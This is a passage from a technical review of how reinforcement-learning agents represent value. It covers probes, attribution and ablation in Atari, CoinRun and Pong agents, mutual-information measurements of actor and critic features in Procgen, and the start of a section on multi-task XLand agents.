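Zhang applied a version of this method to two learned world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on *Breakout* and *Pong*. A learned world model is a network that predicts the next screen of a game. In *Breakout*, linear probes on IRIS recovered the paddle's position almost perfectly and the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85. Zhang then shifted the activations of a middle layer along the probe directions and measured how much IRIS's predictions changed. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with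 a correlation of 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle. Zhang concluded that the model uses these representations.

The evidence is weaker than that correlation suggests. Zhang measured the change as a KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For small shifts in almost any direction, this divergence grows with the square of the shift. A purely quadratic curve over evenly spaced shifts has a correlation of about 0.97 with the size of the shift, so a random direction could have produced the same correlation. Zhang reports no comparison with random directions, and KL divergence doesn't measure whether the predicted ball moved the right way. The comparison between the paddle and ball directions is more informative. At the largest shift, the paddle direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as the ball directions did.

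The study also didn't address value. Its probes decoded positions and scores, the reported shifts were for one model in one game, and a world model predicts screens rather than choosing actions. Its main contribution here is its method, which other work has improved. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) edits the activations of a reinforcement-learning policy, checks whether the preferred action changes as predicted, and compares the edit with a random one of the same size. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares each of its steering directions for a robot policy with three random directions. It finds that a probe's direction can steer the policy after being adjusted for how the action head reads the features.

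Decodable signals can also fail this test. Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted the robot policy's activations by the equivalent of 20% of the task, along a direction from which progress was easy to decode. Probes on later layers detected no change in progress, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the demonstration. The policy might still use progress by reading it from other directions. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* makes a related point about deleting a direction: "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

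Value is harder to test this way than position. If a paddle's apparent position moves left, the correct response is easy to predict. But a state's value is a single number that doesn't indicate which action to take, so an agent whose value estimate was raised might play more cautiously, more boldly or exactly as before. A researcher would need to predict the effect in advance, for instance from pairs of real states that differ in value but otherwise require the same skills.

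### The direct evidence so far

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the held-out-game test on agents that learned many games through reinforcement learning, including Atari and Procgen agents. Probes on agents trained only on *Pong* can't provide this test, because there is no second game to transfer to.

The nearest equivalent comes from robotics. *SAFE* (2025) trained small networks to predict failure from the final hidden layer of robot policies, then tested them on tasks left out of training. Its measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt receives a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, so chance is 50%. Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, the version that did best on new tasks scored 78% on those and 81% on familiar ones.

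Predicting success is closely related to predicting value. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) consider the squared error between a prediction made partway through an episode and the final outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The prediction that minimizes the expected error is the probability of success from that point, which is also the policy's value in an undiscounted win-or-lose task. They tested their predictors on unseen tasks over 21 splits, and those trained with the step-by-step updates that critics use did better than those trained by ordinary classification.

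These results make a common success signal in robot policies plausible, but there are simpler explanations. The best version of *SAFE* adds up its outputs over time, so it would tend to give the right answer if failed attempts lasted longer. A version that doesn't add them up scored almost as well, at 77%, but it has a memory and could also track time. A measure of how much ten sampled actions disagreed, which uses no internal features, scored about 71%. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues likewise found that action probabilities alone could predict success competitively, so part of what transfers may be the policy's uncertainty about its next move.

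The robot policies also learned from demonstrations, not from reward, and they have no critic. Their test tasks involve the same kind of object handling as the training tasks, a much smaller change than from *Bowling* to *Ms. Pac-Man*. *EVOKE* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its probes were trained on 120 text games and tested on 134 others, but both sets contained the same types of task. The probes also predicted the consequences of actions rather than value.

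Language models provide the clearest examples of one direction that works across settings. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used conversations in which a model tries to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs and receives +1 or −1 as feedback. They subtracted the model's average activations just before the text satisfied the rule from its average activations just after. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of text with an ROC-AUC above 95% for 25 rules not used to construct it. In competition mathematics, it separated answers the model was confident about from the rest with an ROC-AUC above 75%. Shifting activations toward high value made the model less likely to reconsider its approach, and shifting them toward low value had the opposite effect.

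This experiment tests both whether the signal transfers and whether the model uses it, but the signal is closer to confidence than to a measured return. Jiang and colleagues studied mainly one model, Qwen3-8B, and acknowledge that their direction may partly reflect quirks of the conversations they built it from. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a narrower transfer, from one set of mathematics problems to another.

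The origin of the direction matters too. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* trained language models to navigate mazes for reward and found a direction that tracked how well things were going and affected behavior in unrelated tasks. The same effects appeared in the models before any maze training. A language model may therefore learn a general representation of success from text, where people discuss success and failure in many activities. An Atari agent that starts from random weights has no text to learn from, so it would have to develop a common signal from the games themselves.

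## Probes and attribution maps in agents trained on one game

Researchers have mostly looked inside game-playing agents trained on a single game. These agents can't be used for the held-out-game test, but studying them can show what information an agent computes value from and whether its policy relies on the same information.

### Value traces and saliency maps in Atari

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) plots the value that a trained network predicted over 30 frames of *Seaquest*, a submarine game. The prediction jumped when an enemy appeared at the left of the screen, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell back to roughly its original level after the enemy disappeared. The agent averaged only 1,705 points against a human expert's 28,010, but its value estimates could still be accurate because they only have to predict its own return.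 The plot covers one short stretch of play and doesn't show which features inside the network produced the predictions.

The *Seaquest* agent is a deep Q-network with no separate critic. It predicts a return for each available action and nearly always takes the action with the highest prediction. Value therefore affects behavior by design, but only through the differences between actions. Predictions of 5 for firing and 4 for waiting lead to the same choice as 2 and 1, although the first position is much better.

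For agents with both an actor and a critic, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, compared what the two outputs depend on. They trained separate agents on *Pong*, *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*. In each agent, one network with a memory led to a final layer that produced both the action scores and the value. Greydanus and colleagues blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much each output changed. A patch's importance for the value was

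½ (V(original) − V(blurred))²

and its importance for the policy was the same quantity summed over the action scores.

The regions that most affected the actor were generally very different from those that most affected the critic. In *Breakout*, the trained policy depended on the ball and paddle, while the value depended on the upper left corner of the brick wall, where the agent was digging a tunnel that would let it score quickly. In *Space Invaders*, a target alien affected the policy first, as the agent took aim, and then the value, shortly before the hit. These maps suggest that the value estimate can change with little effect on the policy, even when both are computed from the same features.

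The evidence is qualitative, and the squared measure does not show whether a region raises or lowers the value. The method also blurs only the current frame, so it can miss an object whose position the network has stored in memory. In *Pong*, for example, blurring the ball as it approached the agent's paddle had little effect. Greydanus and colleagues attributed this to the ball's predictable movement.

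### How attribution works in CoinRun

A 2020 study of CoinRun traced the value estimate to features inside the network and then removed some of those features. The agent runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. It trained for about two billion time steps on the original game, which differs slightly from the Procgen version. Its network has five convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the image, followed by dense layers that combine them. The last layer outputs both the value and the scores for nine actions, so the actor and critic share a torso.

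Value is unusually easy to interpret here because the only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin. Measured in units of that bonus, value is the discounted probability of finishing the level. With a discount factor of 0.999, a coin reached 100 steps from now adds about 90% of the bonus to the value. Since discounting can only lower the value, a value of 0.95 implies at least a 95% chance of success.

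Attribution divides this estimate into contributions from the features of a hidden layer. The estimate is V = F(a), where a is the layer's activations on a given screen and F is the computation that turns them into a value. A simple method multiplies each activation by the gradient, the rate at which V changes with that activation. This method fails when a feature's effect levels off. Suppose V rises one for one with a coin feature until the feature reaches 1, then stays flat. If the feature's activation is 2, the gradient is zero and the method assigns the feature no contribution, although V would be 1 lower if the activation were zero.

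The researchers used a method called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient as all the activations rise together from zero to their actual levels:

attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5 and the coin feature's contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The contributions always add up to V − F(0), where V is the network's actual estimate and F(0) is the estimate it would give if every activation in the layer were zero. The researchers approximated the integral with ten steps.

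They applied the method to the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels, each responding to some pattern wherever it appears on the screen. To find the channels that mattered, they computed attributions for a few thousand screens and summarized them with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of numbers as a sum of a few basic components. The technique can't handle negative numbers, so they first separated the positive attributions from the negative ones. Each component relied mostly on a single channel.

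The researchers labeled the components by looking at the image patches that activated them most strongly. When they reduced one example to four components, one responded to buzzsaws, one to coins, one to enemies moving left, and one to the agent or enemies moving right.

### What raised and lowered predicted success

Coins usually raised the value estimate, while enemies and buzzsaws usually lowered it. The contributions were highly concentrated, with ten combinations of channel and screen position accounting for more than 80% of the total attribution in one example.

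The same analysis explained some of the critic's mistakes. Its estimate once rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, resembled a coin. Another time it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the crouching gray-blue agent resembled a buzzsaw. Neither error affected the agent's behavior, which the researchers attributed to how brief the errors were.

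Some contributions had the wrong sign; a buzzsaw, for example, appeared to raise the estimate. The researchers' best guess was that this happened because objects often appear together. Every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. An object's contribution therefore doesn't establish how the network would value that object alone. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which later moved the coin away from the end of the level, also found the signs hard to interpret. In its attribution maps, the end wall appeared to matter more to the value than the coin did.

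To check their labels, the researchers edited the network. If v is the direction of a component in the space of channels, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes whatever lies along v and leaves everything else unchanged. They multiplied the next layer's weights by P, so that later layers no longer received that component. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused its failures, as a percentage of all levels:

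| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw component removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy component removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The damage was specific. The second edit also caused more collisions with enemies moving right, but enemies can change direction. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible on the screen, the original agent failed because of them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited agent must still have had other ways to detect them.

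The researchers found these components by their effect on the value, but removing them also changed the agent's actions, so the actor and critic use some of the same object detectors. The edit removes the buzzsaw signal from everything downstream, and an actor that responded directly to buzzsaws would fail in the same way. The result therefore doesn't show that the policy uses the value estimate itself.

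### General features or CoinRun's objects?

In the layer the researchers analyzed, the features behind the value estimate are specific to CoinRun. They detect the game's own objects, probably by recognizing small arrangements of pixels, so they would be useless in Pong. A more general signal could form in later layers, where the network combines these contributions into one number. The researchers found those layers much harder to interpret, and the features there seemed to mix several combinations of objects.

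*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) predicted the value output of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, from human concepts such as how many more of each type of piece one side has. These concepts describe what goes into value in chess, but they have no counterpart in most other games.

Even within CoinRun, how an agent represented expected success depended on its training. When the researchers trained an agent on only 100 levels, its estimate of success rose smoothly through each level, apparently because the network had memorized how much time was left. The features behind the estimate responded to irrelevant background objects. This agent completed about 99.9% of its training levels but only about 63% of new ones. Two researchers rated, on average, 20% of features as interpretable after training on 100 levels and 84% after training on 100,000. The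 ratings were subjective and not completely blind, and the raters stopped once the trend seemed clear.

The researchers proposed that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction only if the training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun varies the layout of its objects, and the interpretable features they found were object detectors. By the same reasoning, a general feature for success might require training in which the objects and rules vary too, as they do across many games. The researchers didn't test this extension, and they considered even the original hypothesis "highly unproven".

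Training on varied levels of one game doesn't guarantee accurate values for each level. *Sparse Attention Guided Dynamic Value Estimation for Single-Task Multi-Scene Reinforcement Learning* (2021) kept a CoinRun policy fixed and trained a separate critic for each of 50 levels. The values from these critics fell into several distinct clusters, which ordinary critics did not reproduce. Screens that look alike can have very different values if they come from different levels.

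### Looking for value in Pong without labels

The CoinRun study worked backward from the value output, which is impossible in an actor with its own torso. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for value inside such an actor. They trained agents to play *Pong* against current and earlier versions of themselves, and mainly studied the most capable agent with separate actor and critic networks.

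Their unsupervised probe used no value labels. They adapted contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a quantity by the logical relations it should satisfy. In *Pong*, one player's gain is the other's loss. If a position has value f(s) for one player, the same position seen from the other side, s′, should have value −f(s). The probe's outputs lay between −1 and 1, and its first training term penalized departures from this rule:

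L_consistency = (f(s) + f(s′))²

A probe that always outputs 0 satisfies the rule perfectly, so a second term rewarded outputs close to −1 or 1:

L_informative = (1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)²

The total was L_consistency + α L_informative, with α setting the weight of the second term.

The probe found directions resembling value in late layers of the critic, but only with some versions of the informative term. In the policy network and earlier layers, it mostly found directions that tracked which side the ball was on or approaching. Changing the weight α didn't help much.

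The training terms help explain this. A probe that outputs 1 when the ball is on the opponent's side and −1 when it is on the player's own side satisfies both terms, so its loss is 0. In an even position, the true value is 0 for both players, but a probe that correctly outputs 0 has a loss of 2α. The critic's estimates for most positions were roughly even until the ball had passed a paddle, so for most of each rally, tracking the ball's position gave a lower loss than estimating the value correctly.

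Dumas and colleagues also trained supervised probes on each layer, using the critic's output as labels, and these probes did decode value from the policy network. This is weak evidence that the policy network represents value, because the critic's output was almost flat until the ball passed a paddle. A probe could match most of that output by detecting when the ball passed, and any network that plays *Pong* needs to track the ball.

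They described the work as an initial exploration. They judged the probes from animations and did not score them against the critic's estimates or the actual returns. They also did not thoroughly test a normalization step that might have removed the ball features, or inspect the agents whose actor and critic shared a torso. A reader suggested a better test would be to move the paddle so that it missed the ball by increasing amounts and check whether the probe's output fell accordingly.

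The rule that one player's gain is the other's loss doesn't apply to single-player games, which include most of Atari and all of Procgen. In a comment on the post, Dumas and colleagues outlined an untested alternative. A researcher would make noisier copies of a near-optimal policy and train probes under the constraint that the original policy's value is at least as high as the copies' in every state. Optional terms would also fit the probes to actual returns. A reader replied that using the true reward felt like "cheating" and that it is hard to separate what actually happens from what the agent expected.

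Reliably reading information from a policy network would not show that the policy uses that information. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied language-model agents navigating a small grid. In 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model, a linear probe identified the best move but the agent chose a worse one. The opposite happened in less than 2%.

### Features that predict game variables poorly

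A value estimate can also be read from features that reveal little else about the game. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* used linear probes to predict quantities such as object positions, score and number of lives from the features of agents trained separately on 22 games with Proximal Policy Optimization. The probes' average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.27, compared with 0.38 for probes on a network with random weights and 0.11 for always guessing the most common label.

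Poor play doesn't explain the result. The agents didn't average a positive score in five of the games, but in the other 17 the averages were similar, at 0.26 for the trained networks and 0.35 for the random one. In *Pong*, the agent won by the maximum margin of 21 points, yet its features predicted the game's variables with an F1 score of only 0.09. *Tennis* was the only game in which the trained features did better than the random ones.

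None of these probes were trained to predict value. But each agent's value head was a single linear layer on the same features, so a linear probe could have recovered the critic's value estimate exactly. After training, the value estimate was apparently linearly decodable from the features, while many details of the screen were not. A value probe on such features is therefore less likely to be detecting only the score or the clock, although the results for trained agents don't separate those two variables from the others.

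The test was also strict, because each variable could take up to 256 values and a probe got no credit for a near miss. Features that encoded only the ball's rough position could therefore score badly, even though that might be enough to play well. The researchers called their results preliminary.

*SkyNet* (2026) reports similarly weak probes in a card-playing agent. A linear probe for the agent's true lead over its opponents had an R² of −1.06 in the basic version and −0.33 in a version trained with extra objectives about hidden information, both worse than guessing the average. However, the true lead depends partly on face-down cards, so it differs from the agent's value, which can only reflect what the agent can infer.

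### A foraging agent with a value output nobody decoded

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied a more complex agent but didn't decode its value estimates either. The agent searches a 96-by-96 grid for food and water while avoiding predators. It sees only a small area at a time, so its network keeps a memory of 512 numbers, which both the policy head and the value head take as input.

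The researchers recorded the value output at every step, but their decoders predicted only position. A linear decoder could estimate from the agent's memory where the agent had been and where it would be, up to 50 to 100 steps away. This worked only if the network had also been trained to predict its own position. Without that extra objective, decoding fell to chance and the agent performed worse in large arenas. Reward training alone did not produce a linear code for position, even though knowing its position helped the agent survive. A common value code might also be useful to a multi-game agent, but the standard critic objective doesn't require one.

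One decoder worked across many arenas, but this may not be evidence of a shared code. The decoder was trained on the first 75% of each episode and tested on the last 25%, so it had already seen data from the arenas it was tested on. The arenas also had the same size and orientation.

The results of a value probe on this agent would be easy to misread, because the agent earns up to 0.5 per step for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half their maximum, and it receives all four levels as input. The probe would have to predict returns better than those four levels do to show anything more general about expected success.

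### Why one game can't settle the question

Comparing the value directions of two agents, each trained on a different game, can't replace a test within one multi-game agent, because the order of units in a network is arbitrary. Suppose a value head has weights (1, 0) on two units. Swapping the units, along with all their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged but turns the weights into (0, 1). Two functionally identical agents can therefore have value directions at right angles. Aligning the agents' features first could produce a false match, as in the worked example with x and y.

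Researchers could run a smaller version of the held-out-game test within one game. In CoinRun, they could fit a value probe on scenes where the only danger is a buzzsaw and apply it to scenes where the only danger is an enemy. If a probe on a layer before the last predicted value accurately in the enemy scenes, that would suggest that the network combines different dangers into a common signal by that layer. The signal might still be specific to CoinRun, where every danger can stop the agent from reaching the same coin.

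## How much value information actor and critic networks hold in Procgen

The *Pong* probes gave only weak evidence that a policy network with its own torso represents value. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured how much information about value the actor's and critic's features contain in all 16 Procgen games, both when the two networks share a torso and when each has its own.

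Each game had its own new agent, trained on 200 levels for 25 million time steps. The main results are for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and the measurements were repeated with two related algorithms.

### Mutual information and the four measurements

The mutual information between two quantities is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Here H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an agent's return is equally likely to be 0 or 10, its entropy is one bit. Features that always reveal the return carry one bit of information about it, features that predict it correctly 90% of the time carry 0.53 bits, and unrelated features carry none. Unlike a linear probe, mutual information counts every kind of statistical relationship.

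Garcin and colleagues measured four kinds of information. Z stands for the features on one screen and Z′ for those on the next.

- Level information, I(Z; L), is how much the features reveal about which training level the agent is playing.
- Value information, I(Z; V), is how much they reveal about the return.
- Action information, I((Z, Z′); A), is how much the features of two consecutive screens reveal about the action taken between them.
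- Next-state information, I(Z; Z′), is how much the features on one screen reveal about those on the next.

V is the discounted reward the agent collected from that point on, not the critic's estimate of it, so features that only reproduced the critic's mistakes would not score higher. The researchers estimated all four quantities from 4,096 time steps of play by checking whether moments with similar features also had similar returns, levels or actions.

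In Garcin and colleagues' charts, level information runs from about 2.0 to 3.5 and value information from about 0.3 to 0.75. If these are in natural-log units, as is usual for this estimator, identifying the current level with certainty among 200 equally common levels would give a score of ln 200, or about 5.3. A score of 2.5 would be equivalent to narrowing the 200 levels down to about 16. In an earlier paper, *DRED* (2024), a classifier could identify the current level 49% of the time when training sampled 200 levels uniformly, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

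Level information matters because it limits how badly an agent can overfit. If all values lie between −D/2 and D/2 and there are n training levels, the gap between the average return on training levels and on all levels is at most

√(2D² × I(Z; L) / n)

where Z is the actor's features. In a game with values between 0 and 10, D is 20. With 200 levels and level information of 2.5, the gap can be at most about 3.2 points. This is only an upper limit, so an agent with a lot of level information may still generalize well.

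### Why acting and predicting value need different features

Garcin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary assembly line. An agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. It earns a higher reward for a correct decision than for a mistake, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. Levels differ in the types, number and order of parts.

The best action depends only on whether the current part is good or defective. The agent's features could therefore take just two values, one for "accept" and one for "reject". These features contain full information about the action but none about the next state, because the next part may be good or defective regardless of the current one.

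The critic has to represent how many parts of the level are left. If each correct decision earns 1 point and there is no discounting, the value for a perfect agent with five parts left is 5, whether the current part is good or not. The next value will be 4, so the critic's current features predict its next ones well. Its features also carry more information about the level, since a value of 8 rules out every level with fewer than eight parts.

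The actor's two values don't show how many parts remain, so they can't replace the critic's count. An agent that saw only the critic's count couldn't tell whether the current part is defective, so it would do best to reject every part to avoid ending the episode early.

The researchers conclude from this that a shared torso generally can't be optimal for both the actor and the critic. This conclusion depends on defining optimal features as those that allow the best possible performance with the fewest distinct values. A torso that tracked both the current part and the number remaining would let both heads work perfectly, but it would hold more information than either head needs. Real torsos may well have room for both pieces of information, so the example gives a reason to expect specialization but doesn't imply that an actor's features must lack value information.

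### The effect of separate torsos

The table shows how PPO's features changed, on average across Procgen, when the actor and critic had separate torsos instead of a shared one:

| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| The level | −20% | +35% |
| The value | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken | +23% | −48% |
| The next state | −96% | +324% |

Most of these changes fit the assembly-line example. The actor gained action information and lost nearly all its next-state information, while the critic changed in the opposite direction. The critic also gained level information as the actor lost it. Value information doesn't fit the example, because the actor's rose almost as much as the critic's and ended at about 97% of the critic's amount.

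The shared and separate designs differed in training schedule as well as in their torsos. In Garcin and colleagues' settings, the shared network trained on each batch of play three times, while the separate actor trained on it once and the separate critic nine times. This may explain some of the differences in results. The separate design's better scores are less likely to come from extra capacity, since it also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

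### How an actor without value training gains value information

The separate actor has no value head, and value-prediction errors never update its torso. The critic can influence the actor only through the advantages used in the policy update. Garcin and colleagues considered two ways this could raise the actor's value information. The advantages might train the actor's torso to extract the same information as the critic. Or they might change how the agent plays, so that it sees more screens that reveal its future return. The actor's features would then contain more value information because the screens do.

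To tell these apart, the researchers divided the information in the features by the information in the screens themselves, O:

share extracted = I(Z; V) / I(O; V)

If the actor had learned to extract value better, this share should have risen. It hardly moved:

| PPO features | Share of value information | Share of level information |
|---|---|---|
| Shared torso | 89.3% ± 2 | 65.2% ± 3 |
| Separate actor | 90.1% ± 4 | 52.3% ± 3 |
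| Separate critic | 93.7% ± 3 | 88.4% ± 2 |

The ± figures are standard errors. The actor's value information rose by 37% while its share of the value information in the screens stayed nearly constant, so the amount in the screens must have risen by roughly 36%. The researchers did find more value information in the screens when the torsos were separate. They concluded that the critic influences which situations the agent encounters, and that in PPO it does not appear to teach the actor to encode value.

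The critic's estimate for the current state doesn't change the average policy update, but PPO's advantages also include the critic's estimates for later states. Those states depend on the action, so errors in these estimates can bias the update toward some actions over others.

A simpler explanation for the more informative screens is that the agents with separate torsos also played better. A competent agent makes fewer random mistakes, so its return may be easier to predict. But one experiment suggests that better play isn't the full explanation. The researchers gave the critic an extra objective called MICo, which arranges features so that the distance between two states reflects their difference in value. In most cases this increased the value information in the screens, although it generally made the agents play worse.

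Work on robot control also suggests that the critic affects data collection. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) shrank the actor to as little as 1% of its normal size and found that it collected worse data while the critic underestimated values. Making the critic's estimates less pessimistic often restored much of the lost performance. In their algorithms, however, the actor directly maximizes the critic's output, so the critic has more influence than in PPO.

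The test of the extracted share has two weaknesses. The share was already near 90% with a shared torso, so it had little room to rise, and a standard error of 4 points could hide a small increase. The denominator is hard to estimate, because a Procgen screen consists of 12,288 numbers and the sample had only 4,096 time steps. The estimates sometimes implied that a torso contained more information than the screen it receives, which is impossible, so the researchers capped the share at 100%.

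An actor could also have a high share without computing anything like a value estimate, since a torso that copied the screen unchanged would have a share of 100%. But the trained actor discarded information selectively, keeping about 90% of the value information and about half of the level information. A comparison with an untrained torso would show how much of this selectivity came from training.

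### The dispute over predicting value

Before these measurements, researchers disagreed about whether an actor benefits from features trained to predict value. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that such training encourages an agent to memorize levels. Their main example is a pair of levels in *Ninja*, a Procgen game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal to its right. The opening screens are equivalent apart from their colors, and the best move is the same in both. But a trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, so with a discount factor of 0.999, the opening positions are worth about 9.76 and 9.51.

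The agent can't see the rest of the level, so it can predict the difference in value between the two openings only by recognizing the level, for instance from a black or blue background. Such cues don't help it choose a move and are misleading in a new level. A PPO agent trained on 200 levels predicted different values for the two openings. In a single *Ninja* level, its value estimate also rose almost linearly during the episode, which suggests that it had memorized how many steps were left. An agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this linear trend.

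Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. In most games, the agents with larger errors in predicted value did better on new levels. This correlation is weak evidence that accurate value prediction harms an actor, because training on more levels both makes values harder to fit and improves generalization.

Their alternative design gave more direct evidence. It used separate torsos and trained the actor to predict the advantage of its actions, which depends less on the length of the level than value does. When they trained the actor to predict value instead, the agents did worse on new levels in most games. But the agents also did worse on the training levels, so memorization may not be the only reason.

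Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, had reached a more favorable view of value prediction. Their algorithm gives the actor and critic separate torsos but adds a second value head to the actor. Training alternates between two phases. The first updates the policy and critic as in PPO. After 32 rounds of this, an auxiliary phase trains the actor's torso to predict returns while keeping its policy nearly unchanged, using the loss

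½(V_actor(s) − target)² + β × KL(old policy, new policy)

The first term is the error of the actor's value head, and the second penalizes changes in the action probabilities, with β setting the strength of the penalty. This process, called value distillation, is meant only to improve the features that the policy uses. The agent never uses the extra head to choose actions or compute advantages.

Phasic policy gradient learned faster than PPO in nearly every Procgen game. Cobbe and colleagues also found that PPO did much worse with entirely separate networks than with a shared one, and they considered feature sharing critical in these games. Garcin and colleagues instead found that PPO scored better with separate torsos. Part of the disagreement may come from their schedule of one pass for the actor and nine for the critic, the same schedule that Raileanu and Fergus had selected for their own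 design.

Raileanu and Fergus compared phasic policy gradient with their own advantage-based design on a scale where ordinary PPO scores 100. Phasic policy gradient scored higher on training levels (144.5 against 131.0) but lower on new ones (152.2 against 162.3). This fits the view that value prediction favors familiar levels, but results varied widely between games. On new levels, phasic policy gradient did better in *StarPilot* (47.2 against 36.4) and worse in *Climber* (2.8 against 7.8).

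### Data diversity as a possible resolution

Garcin and colleagues suggest that the effect of value prediction depends on which kind of value information the actor learns. They split it into two parts:

I(Z; V) = I(Z; V | L) + [I(Z; L) − I(Z; L | V)]

The first term is the information about value that remains once the level is known. In *Ninja*, the visible distance to the goal would contribute to it, because a closer goal means a higher value in any level. An actor can use this information in new levels. The part in brackets is information specific to particular levels, such as a background color that happens to appear in a short level, and it encourages overfitting.

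The amount and variety of data may determine whether a network learns features specific to a few levels or features that predict value in many. In the experiments, a round of PPO used 16,384 time steps of play, whereas an auxiliary phase of phasic policy gradient used 524,288, collected over 32 rounds. Recognizing a few levels may be enough to predict most returns in a small batch, but a larger and more varied batch favors the more general features.

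*PPG Reloaded* (2023) had already found that data diversity and the penalty on policy changes accounted for the gains of phasic policy gradient. Frequent distillation worked as well as infrequent distillation if the data stayed diverse and the penalty was kept. Garcin and colleagues repeated the batch-size experiment while tracking the actor's features. Most of the increase in level information came from additional training updates. Value information and scores rose only when the batches were large and varied.

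Other training objectives showed a similar pattern. Applying MICo to PPO's actor raised the actor's share of level information from 52.3% to 84.7%, and MICo generally lowered scores. Training the actor to predict how the game changes from one screen to the next improved scores in the algorithms with large batches but not in PPO. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of screens, helped all the algorithms. The researchers therefore hypothesize that which quantity an actor learns to predict matters less than whether the resulting features work across levels.

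In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moon, Lee and Song (2022) measured how far a critic update that improves the prediction for one state also improves it for another, using the cosine similarity between the two states' gradients. The similarity fell as they increased the number of training levels up to 200, which they interpreted as a sign that the critic was increasingly memorizing individual states. Updating the critic less often, on more data, increased the similarity again. Their algorithm, delayed-critic policy gradient, updates the critic this way while using a shared torso, and it generalizes better than earlier methods.

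The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The separate actor in phasic policy gradient extracted 75.5% of the available level information, compared with 65.2% for ordinary PPO with a shared torso, yet phasic policy gradient generalizes better than PPO. Encoding a lot of level information therefore doesn't always hurt generalization much. A stronger test would estimate I(Z; V | L) directly and check whether it rises with batch size.

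Designers still disagree with the idea that value should always shape the actor's features. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) adopts the separate torsos and advantage head of Raileanu and Fergus. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) uses the actor's features as input to the critic but prevents the critic's errors from changing them. Liu and colleagues instead give the critic the identity of the current level as input.

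### Amount and form

These measurements extend the first grade of the question to the actor. Within each game, the features of a policy network with its own torso contain much of the value information available on the screen, even though the network was not trained to predict value. This doesn't imply that a linear probe could recover that information.

The measurements also don't establish that the policy relies on value information. Training the actor to predict changes in the game generally reduced its value information, and tended to improve scores in the two algorithms with large batches. Better play therefore doesn't always require more value information in the actor.

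Mutual information can't show whether an agent uses one value code across games or a separate code for each, because it stays the same under any reversible transformation of the features, including one that changes the readout direction. In the worked example with features x and y, an agent that encodes value as x in both games has exactly as much value information in each game as an agent that uses x in one and y in the other. Each Procgen agent also learned only one game.

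Researchers could repeat these measurements for each game on a single agent trained on all 16, to see whether its actor keeps value information in every game. They would still need the held-out-game test to compare the readout directions.

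## Internal states of agents trained on many tasks

The Procgen agents each learned one game. A DeepMind agent trained on many games provides more direct evidence about a common value code. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained this agent, with a single set of weights, on hundreds of thousands of generated 3D games in XLand. They then mapped its internal activity in games it had never played and marked the states in which it predicted a high return.

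### Tasks built from common parts

An XLand task combines a world, a game and the policies of the other players. The world is a generated landscape with objects and players in their starting positions. The game gives each player a goal, which describes the relations that should hold between things in the world. The four possible relations are one thing being near another, on it, holding it or seeing it. These relations, applied to players, colored floors and nine movable objects, yield 212 basic conditions, such as a purple sphere being near the opponent.

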